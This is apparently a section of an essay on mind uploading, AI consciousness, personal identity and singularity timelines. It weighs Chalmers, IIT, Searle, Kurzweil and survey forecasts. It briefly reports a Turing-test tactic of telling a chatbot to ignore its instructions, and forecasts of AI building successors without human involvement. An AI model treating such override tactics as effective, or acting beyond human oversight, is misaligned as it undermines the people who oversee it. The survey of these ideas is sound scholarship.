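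The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a faithful copy of a brain would be conscious whatever it was made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each part's next state depends on the other parts and on signals from outside. He claims that two systems with the same organisation, described in enough detail to determine everything they would do, have the same experiences. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

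He imagines surgeons replacing his neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, while he watches a basketball game. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did, so the organisation of the brain doesn't change.
2. The patient's behaviour therefore doesn't change either, including what he says about his experience.
3. Suppose that the all-silicon brain at the end feels nothing. Then experience either stopped suddenly at one replacement or faded over many.
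4. If it stopped suddenly, swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules of one, switched off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it faded, then halfway through the patient sees a dull pink but sincerely says that the players' shirts are bright red. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he feels.
6. Rational, attentive beings are not so wrong about their own experience.

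The silicon brain must therefore be conscious after all. Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility and not as a proof.

If no chip could do a neuron's job, we could conclude nothing about silicon from the argument. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can support the organisation that consciousness needs. In such a world, the principle would be true but would not help anyone who wanted to upload.

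The premise that rational beings can't be so wrong about their experience is the weakest. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while the halfway patient's is not. But anyone who distrusts an all-silicon brain's reports about its experience has little reason to trust the halfway patient's, because the same organisation produces both. All the evidence that people judge their experience reliably comes from entirely biological brains.

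Mogensen also disputes that consciousness would have to disappear either suddenly or gradually. If consciousness has vague boundaries, there may be stages at which the patient is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. If it also depends on the activity of the brain as a whole, replacing some neurons need not produce someone who is definitely conscious but sees duller colours, and so nobody would be both definitely conscious and badly mistaken about their own experience.

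Chalmers has a second argument, which he considers stronger. Suppose his neurons give him an experience of red and a silicon duplicate experiences blue. If surgeons replace the brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps must change the colour by a noticeable amount. They could install the chips for that tenth beside the neurons, with a switch between them. Flicking the switch would turn the patient's experience from red to blue and back, but the patient would notice nothing, even while watching closely. Chalmers finds this absurd, but Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that introspection may well miss a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before.

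Schwitzgebel's objection seems sound, since introspection is a process in the brain and can't detect a difference that never reaches it. But if, as the objection allows, a change of material can alter experience unnoticed, the colours people see might be switching all the time, because the molecules in everyone's neurons change constantly.

### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed and Christof Koch has promoted, consciousness depends on physical causes and effects inside a system, regardless of what the system does. A quantity called Φ measures how far the system's effects on itself exceed those of its parts taken separately. If two switches each copy the other's last state, cutting the links between them changes how the pair behaves, so Φ is above zero. If each switch copies only its own last state,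 there are no links to cut and Φ is zero. Under IIT, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious.

Two systems can do the same thing with very different values of Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small systems that pass through the same states. In one, the three units form a single whole with a Φ of 21. In another, signals run only from the first unit to the other two, and the system as a whole has no Φ. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a network of four logic gates and a simple 117-gate computer that simulates it. The four gates form a minimal conscious system, but the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero.

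Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, conclude from integrated information theory that a computer can simulate a system without replicating its experience, whatever that system does. They think this possibly holds even for a simulation of every neuron in a human brain. *Consciousness* (2014) explains that each component of a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others, so a computer probably breaks up into many tiny systems with almost no Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness. Nobody has calculated Φ for a real computer or a real brain, so the claim about brain emulation is an extrapolation from toy examples.

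Under IIT, an artificial brain with much the same physical causal structure as a natural one would be conscious, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021). The theory's supporters could therefore accept that Chalmers's patient stays conscious as long as each chip keeps its neuron's physical connections, but they reject his principle when the connections exist only in software.

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, changes the operation to test that case. Each neuron moves into an outside computer together with its links to the neurons already there, so Φ falls while behaviour stays the same. The patient is Tononi, and after the operation "Twin Tononi" still believes in IIT and is still certain that he is conscious. When he learns about the replacement, he has to give up either IIT or his belief that he is conscious.

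Shanahan then asks whether the real Tononi would accept 10,000 dollars to have his brain switched to the simulation, undergo torture, and switch back with no memory of it. According to integrated information theory (IIT), nobody would suffer. Shanahan doubts that anyone would agree, but a refusal would prove little, because someone who is 95% sure of IIT still faces a one-in-twenty chance of real torture.

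His other objection is harder to answer. Tononi and his twin say they are conscious for matching reasons and through matching chains of cause and effect, so Tononi's high Φ seems to play no part in what he says. Defenders can reply, as *Only what exists can cause* argues, that the computer is a mere collection of parts and only the parts cause anything, whereas a conscious brain acts as a whole. The reply is consistent, but only someone who already accepts the theory has reason to believe it.

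IIT also conflicts with Chalmers's premise about sudden loss. The journal version of *Consciousness* considers what would happen if the fibres joining the two halves of the brain gradually weakened. If each half has a Φ of 90 and the whole brain starts at 100, one mind abruptly becomes two as the whole brain's Φ falls smoothly from 91 to 89. No physical quantity jumps, but IIT's rule that only the highest Φ counts gives a reason for a sudden change at that particular step.

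The best evidence for IIT comes from experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the response. In conscious people the response is widespread and varied, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local or becomes uniform. An index of this complexity has so far separated conscious people from unconscious ones in every condition tested. But sleep and anaesthesia change the brain's functional organisation along with its physical causes, so the result also fits Chalmers's view. Deciding between the theories would take a system with the same functional organisation as a brain but different physical causes, such as an emulation, but both theories predict that the emulation would say it was conscious.

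### Searle and the simulated storm

The philosopher John Searle denied that organisation alone, regardless of the hardware, is enough to produce a mind. In his best-known example, someone who can't read Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. Searle concluded that running a program doesn't produce understanding. He added that simulating a process doesn't reproduce it, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

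In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers (2014) replies that whether a simulation preserves a property depends on the property. A simulation doesn't preserve wetness, which depends on the material, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation. The comparison with a storm therefore assumes that consciousness is like wetness, which is the point in dispute.

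In Searle's own account of the replacement operation, the patient's experience shrinks, and he hears his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me" when he sees nothing and wants to cry out. Chalmers asks where in the brain this horror could occur, since the remaining neurons do only what they would have done anyway and Searle doesn't believe that the chips have thoughts. This is a strong reply. Searle would have done better to say that the patient never notices the loss, though that again raises the question of whether a rational person can be so mistaken.

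In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related view, that consciousness may depend on features of living things, such as metabolism, that a program only simulates. Kanai and Ma (2026) reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to name the causal structure it lacks. They accept that the simulation must match the brain's behaviour and also respond as the brain would when someone interferes with its internal parts. This second requirement rules out a film of a brain or a huge table of ready-made answers.

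Kanai and Ma prove that such a system would be conscious if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, though they admit that the proof follows almost immediately from the assumption. Their paper is more useful for identifying where this view differs from IIT. IIT analyses a computer at the level of its hardware and allows consciousness at only one level. If a system can be conscious at several levels, a computer simulating a brain might be conscious at the level of the simulated neurons even though it is not conscious at the level of its transistors. It is not obvious that sceptics should carry the burden of proof. Every system known to be conscious is alive, and a person deciding whether to destroy a living brain could reasonably ask supporters of uploading for evidence first.

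### Kurzweil's pattern and the duplicate

If the copy is conscious, Kurzweil thinks it could also be the same person, because he believes a person is a pattern. In *Who am I — What am I*, an essay his website republished in 2020, he compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water is always new. He says that his body and brain replace all their particles within weeks. That is an exaggeration, since most neurons in the cortex keep the same DNA for life, but he needs only the weaker claim that people survive a great deal of replacement.

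He then raises the main objection himself. Someone could copy his pattern while he slept, and he might never know. If they told him in the morning that they no longer needed his old body, he would object. So the copy is not him, and destroying the original would kill him. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it should kill him too. But natural processes gradually replace him all the time, and Kurzweil leaves this puzzle unsolved.

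The doubtful step is the claim that gradual replacement is equivalent to copying the original and then destroying it. The two procedures end with the same objects but produce them differently, and many theories hold that personal identity depends on how the later person came from the earlier one.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity may not be what people should care about. Suppose that surgeons put the two halves of Dave's brain into two new bodies, and that both patients wake with his memories and character. If both were Dave, they would be the same person, but one can leave the room while the other stays. Nothing favours one over the other, so neither is Dave. Yet it would be strange to say that Dave has died because both transplants succeeded, since he would have survived if only one had. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity is what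 matters, and Dave has it with both patients.

Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, defends uploading with a similar distinction, between types and tokens. Two printed copies of a novel are the same type (the novel) but different tokens (the physical books). Uploading saves the type but loses the token, and Walker thinks a person may have good reason to accept that loss. People who mainly want their projects and relationships to continue may agree, though those who want to experience that future themselves may not.

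### Three ways to upload

Chalmers applies these ideas to three procedures. In non-destructive uploading, the original, BioDave, goes on living beside the upload, DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is still Dave and so keeps Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could make him Dave, so destructive uploading seems to kill Dave.

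Gradual uploading suggests that the result would be the same person. In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months, and he stays conscious throughout. If no single month's operation turns him into someone else, the wholly artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives at each of these speeds, there seems to be no reason he would die if the surgeons replaced everything at once.

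The two arguments can't both be right. An optimist can say that non-destructive uploading splits Dave in two, as in Parfit's cases. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages carry identity from one system to the next, so removing them makes a difference. Dave might also survive by degrees, a little less each month, though ordinary changes in the brain might then be slowly killing everyone. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

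Philosophers as a group are less optimistic. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them that Chalmers cites, 38% thought that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt the body from new matter, and 31% thought the person would die. A 2020 repeat of the survey included a question about uploading, and about 27% chose survival and 54% chose death. An upload keeps even less of the original than a teleported body does, which may explain the difference.

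### Whether physics forbids an exact copy

Duplicates cause trouble only if someone can make them. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider can scan, copy and predict a brain. The relevant result is the no-cloning theorem. Suppose that a machine copies a particle in state |0⟩ to give |00⟩ and one in state |1⟩ to give |11⟩. A particle can also be in a mixture of the two, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the machine turns it into

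a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

but two true copies would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

These match only if a or b is zero, so no machine can copy every unknown state. Physicists can transfer such a state to another particle, but the transfer destroys the original.

If a person's identity depended on states of this kind, there could never be two Daves, so the example behind the duplication objection would be impossible. Uploading from a scan of the synapses would also fail, because the scan would not capture those states.

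Aaronson considers the question open and is sceptical of his own proposal. The proposal would be false if outsiders could predict a brain as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator, whose outputs are uncertain but have known probabilities. There is good reason to expect that they could, because the brain is warm and wet, and these conditions disturb quantum states very quickly. Aaronson also distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass for human, and only the second is clearly unaffected by his worry.

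### A mind that is 99.9% cloud

Kurzweil's main proposal is to add remote computing to a brain that stays alive. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI could still end the person being enhanced. If a person is a pattern, a radical enhancement may change the pattern so much that the result is somebody else. Requiring the pattern to continue in the same brain would keep a duplicate from counting as the same person, but moving the pattern to a computer would then break that continuity. And if chips can't support consciousness, replacing the brain tissue that does would leave no conscious person.

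A woman's cortex could work normally while a cloud extension did 99.9% of her processing. Kurzweil expects extensions to do about this share in the 2030s. Schneider's argument seems to apply to her, since so little of the system is the original.

But the share of processing done by computers is a poor guide to what the woman has lost, because engineers can raise it to 99.9% by adding computers, without removing anything from her brain. If the brain's processing is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, anyone with sole use of eight Nvidia B300 chips already gets 99.95% of his processing from them. If it is at the top, he gets only 17%. Nobody would say that whether he is still alive depends on which estimate is right.

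What the cloud has taken over matters more. If the link fails while the woman's memories and aims are still in her cortex, she is the same person with a much slower mind. If her brain has come to rely on the cloud for them, the cloud is the better candidate for being her, and if the cloud keeps running, she may have split in two. Chalmers thinks that a person can survive even a complete change of mental design if each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. But small losses add up. If each yearly upgrade preserves 90% of what makes her who she is, about 35% is left after ten years and about 10% after 22.

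| View | While her brain works | If her brain dies and the cloud runs on |
|---|---|---|
| A person is a living brain | She survives, with a powerful tool | She is dead |
| A person is a continuing psychology | She survives if her memories and aims change gradually | She survives if the cloud holds them and is conscious |
| Parfit: identity is not what matters | What matters continues to a degree | It continues to the degree that the cloud preserves it |
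| IIT, with an ordinary computer as the cloud | Only her brain is conscious | Nothing like her consciousness remains |

If engineers build the cloud from brain-like hardware, IIT implies that a close enough link could give the combined system a higher Φ than her cortex has. Her cortex would then stop being a conscious system in its own right, and a larger mind would take its place. This would be the reverse of splitting a brain. Even with all her neurons alive, the result would be close to what Schneider fears.

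Schneider's argument is therefore strong against replacing the brain but weaker against adding to it. For people who merge with computers to escape death, adding to the brain only postpones the choice about uploading until the brain starts to fail. By then, they may have moved so many memories to the cloud that their brains could no longer function without it.

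## What dates the evidence supports

Human-level AI, an intelligence explosion and a merger need separate dates because none of them guarantees the others. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, but people often argue about these as if they were one forecast. Thousands of people have estimated when human-level AI will arrive, a few have estimated when an intelligence explosion will happen, and forecasts of a merger are scarce.

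### Forecasts that have come due

In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists this forecast beside several others by leading researchers. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Because the catalogue collects failures, it can't show how often forecasters are right. But the errors are all dates that were too early, and they can be large even when the event does happen. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess title within ten years, and it took 39.

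Moravec's forecast is more instructive because he gave numbers. In 1988 he expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010, when he thought supercomputers would match the brain at ten trillion operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed early, and by the end of 2010 the fastest ran at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 250 times his figure, but no program could make it behave like a person. He later moved the date to about 2040. His first forecast is clear evidence that a correct projection of hardware speed can still give the wrong date for AI.

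Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, may still prove right, partly because it covers 25 years. But he also wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, and that deadline passed in 2023.

### Kurzweil's record

RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) repeats Kurzweil's claim that 86% of his predictions come true. The figure comes from his own 2010 review of 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning they came true within a year or two. Together these are 127 of the 147, or 86%. He called 17 partly correct and three wrong.

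In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through a website that awarded points for good works, graded more harshly. In 2020, 34 volunteers from the online community LessWrong graded 105 statements about 2019 from the same book.

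| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the grades they gave, so 42% doesn't quite mean that 42% of the predictions came true. The result hardly changed when Armstrong gave each of the nine volunteers equal weight.

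Some of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from vague wording, which a forecaster naturally reads in his own favour. Some comes from how the graders divided the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who marked the first half false and the second half true gave him one out of two, although the second half was hardly a prediction. Linked predictions also tend to fail together, so 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent forecasts.

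The grades for 2019 were worse and more emphatic. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52% of the predictions were graded plain "false" and only 12% plain "true". The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people couldn't tell who was really in the room. These scores show that Kurzweil grades himself far too generously and that his accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. They still aren't enough to call him a poor forecaster, because nobody has graded a comparable list that anyone else made in 1999.

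Kurzweil's defenders say he is usually late rather than wrong. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that many of his 2009 predictions that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020. This is fair evidence about the direction of technology but weak evidence for a date. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil says he began to study technological trends because companies fail by getting their timing wrong. The size of the delay also matters. If he is always about ten years early, his 2005 forecast for 2045 becomes 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the 40 years become 80 and the date becomes 2085, close to the 2084 implied by the average pace in his own hardware data. The record is too short to decide between these dates.

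A commenter under Armstrong's post wrote that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, for example by predicting chips made from carbon nanotubes, but had done much better on software such as speech recognition and machine translation. This is only one reader's impression, but it fits what has happened since. It makes Kurzweil's date for human-level AI more credible and his date for a merger less credible, because a merger needs nanorobots or something equally difficult in living tissue.

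### The bet on a Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil bet on the earlier date, wagering against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in each trial. The computer has to pass on two counts:

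1. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking is the harder requirement. Even if the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, the computer would still miss the top two by chance in up to half of the trials. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. They also bar people whose intelligence has been raised by machines, inside or outside the skull, from serving as judges or human candidates, so nobody who had merged with a computer could take part.

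A program has already passed a much easier test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), 284 students and online workers played 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time and then chose which was human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was told to act as a shy 19-year-old who uses slang and writes very short messages, and in 36% when it was given only a minimal instruction to seem human. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, which shows that they weren't just guessing.

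Each game lasted at most five minutes, divided between two conversations, so a judge in the bet has about 48 times as long with each candidate. The interrogators were amateurs who mostly made small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Those who said something bizarre or told the program to ignore its instructions did best, and a judge with two hours could try every such trick. Marcus objects in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that a program able to fool ordinary people may not fool a trained judge. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports a repeat of the test with 15-minute conversations, which slightly weakens the objection about time but doesn't address the one about expertise.

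The bet remains open. Kurzweil rejected an earlier claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of such dubious claims. Metaculus is a site that combines its users' forecasts. In the autumn of 2025, the combined forecast of 524 users on its question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a separate question, 174 users forecast that an AI would first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test in April 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2033.

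If Kurzweil wins the bet, he will have shown less than he hoped for in 2002. Jones and Bergen found that ignorance was one of the best signs of a human, since a program tends to know too much. A machine has to hide its strengths to pass, so the date it passes is weak evidence of when machines matched people at useful work. Machines may reach that level years before or after one can pass as human for two hours.

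### Forecasts of human-level AI

Kurzweil told RIA Novosti that when he first predicted 2029, in 1999, Stanford held a conference where the experts agreed the event would happen but expected it to take 100 years. Forecasts have since moved much closer to his date, though how much closer depends on how the event is defined.

In July 2026 Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The weakly general AI has to pass tests of language, school mathematics and game playing. The general system also has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, so a machine that did all office work perfectly would still fail without good robotics. On another question, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but parity only requires a machine to outscore two of three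 graduate students in a two-hour exam.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition when it surveyed a panel of experts in the spring of 2026. AI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of forecasters with excellent records. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, the overall chance of arrival by the experts' median year of 2050 would be only 40%, and it would reach 50% some time later. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

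The wording of a forecasting question can shift the answer by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Assuming that science continued without major disruption, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave even odds that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI researchers evidently have no stable view of when AI will match people, and their median dates should not be treated as precise to the year.

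The 2029 date is a typical forecast under the easier definitions but about two decades early under the demanding ones. Kurzweil's current definition, a machine that matches experts in every field at once, is one of the demanding ones.

### Claims that it has already begun

Some technology leaders say that the singularity is under way. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He meant the beginning of an intelligence explosion, since he called the use of AI in AI research a "larval" form of self-improvement. He can't have meant a limit to prediction, because he also forecast what AI will do in each of the next few years. Musk announced on X in January 2026 that "We have entered the Singularity", in reply to a programmer amazed at how much he had built with AI over Christmas. That is accelerating change in its weak sense, since one person's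 burst of productivity doesn't show that each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a forecast that is easier to check. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Such an AI would remove people from Good's loop, but the loop could still run slowly. The best public evidence that research has sped up is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but a one-time increase in speed would explain that finding at least as well as an explosion would. No one yet has a sound basis for dating the explosion.

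### Forecasts of a merger

Kurzweil gives the most detailed dates for the merger. RIA Novosti reports that he expects nanorobots in the early 2030s. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* adds his prediction that by the late 2020s, the messages and videos people leave online will allow convincing digital copies of them, though these would be simulations, not emulations. Altman wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger between 2025 and 2075, a 50-year range that mainly reflects uncertainty.

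The only large survey of specialists concerns uploading. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, questioned 312 neuroscientists in 2024, 33 of them experts on the physical traces of memory and the rest contributors to a conference on computational neuroscience. The survey covered memory, brain preservation and emulation, not implants in healthy people. An emulation had to behave so much like the original brain that nobody could tell the two apart. The respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that one would exist, and these are the medians:

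| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist thus expects the first emulated worm in the year when Kurzweil expects people to have fully merged with AI.

The dates for humans are rough because respondents had to choose from a list on which 2125 followed 2095, so "2125" covers anything from about 2110 to the late 2130s. Only 12% of the memory experts and 7% of the conference group replied, and they may be more interested in such questions than their colleagues. Two of the three researchers who ran the survey have also argued publicly for preserving brains in the hope of later revival. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading had no special reason to answer.

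On these medians human-level AI comes first by a wide margin, even on the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition. But the two sets of dates aren't independent, because AI that could do the work of neuroscientists would speed up neuroscience, and it is unclear how many respondents allowed for that. Suppose that 2125 assumes research at a human pace, that human-level AI arrives in year A, and that afterwards everything becomes instantaneous except a share s of the remaining work, such as slow experiments on living tissue. The first human emulation then comes in

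A + s × (2125 − A)

The date is about 2088 if A is 2050 and half of the work can't be hurried, and 2041 if A is 2032 and only a tenth can't be. If A is 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, an emulation by 2045 requires s, the share of work that can't be hurried, to be at most 16/96, or one sixth. Nobody has measured s, and it would be different for an implant or a nanorobot. Since either would need long trials in living people, one sixth seems optimistic.

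A merger by 2045 is therefore possible, but mainly if human-level AI arrives early and then greatly speeds up biological research. In that case, the AI helping people merge with computers would already be at least as capable as they are, and it would have had years to improve itself before the merger.
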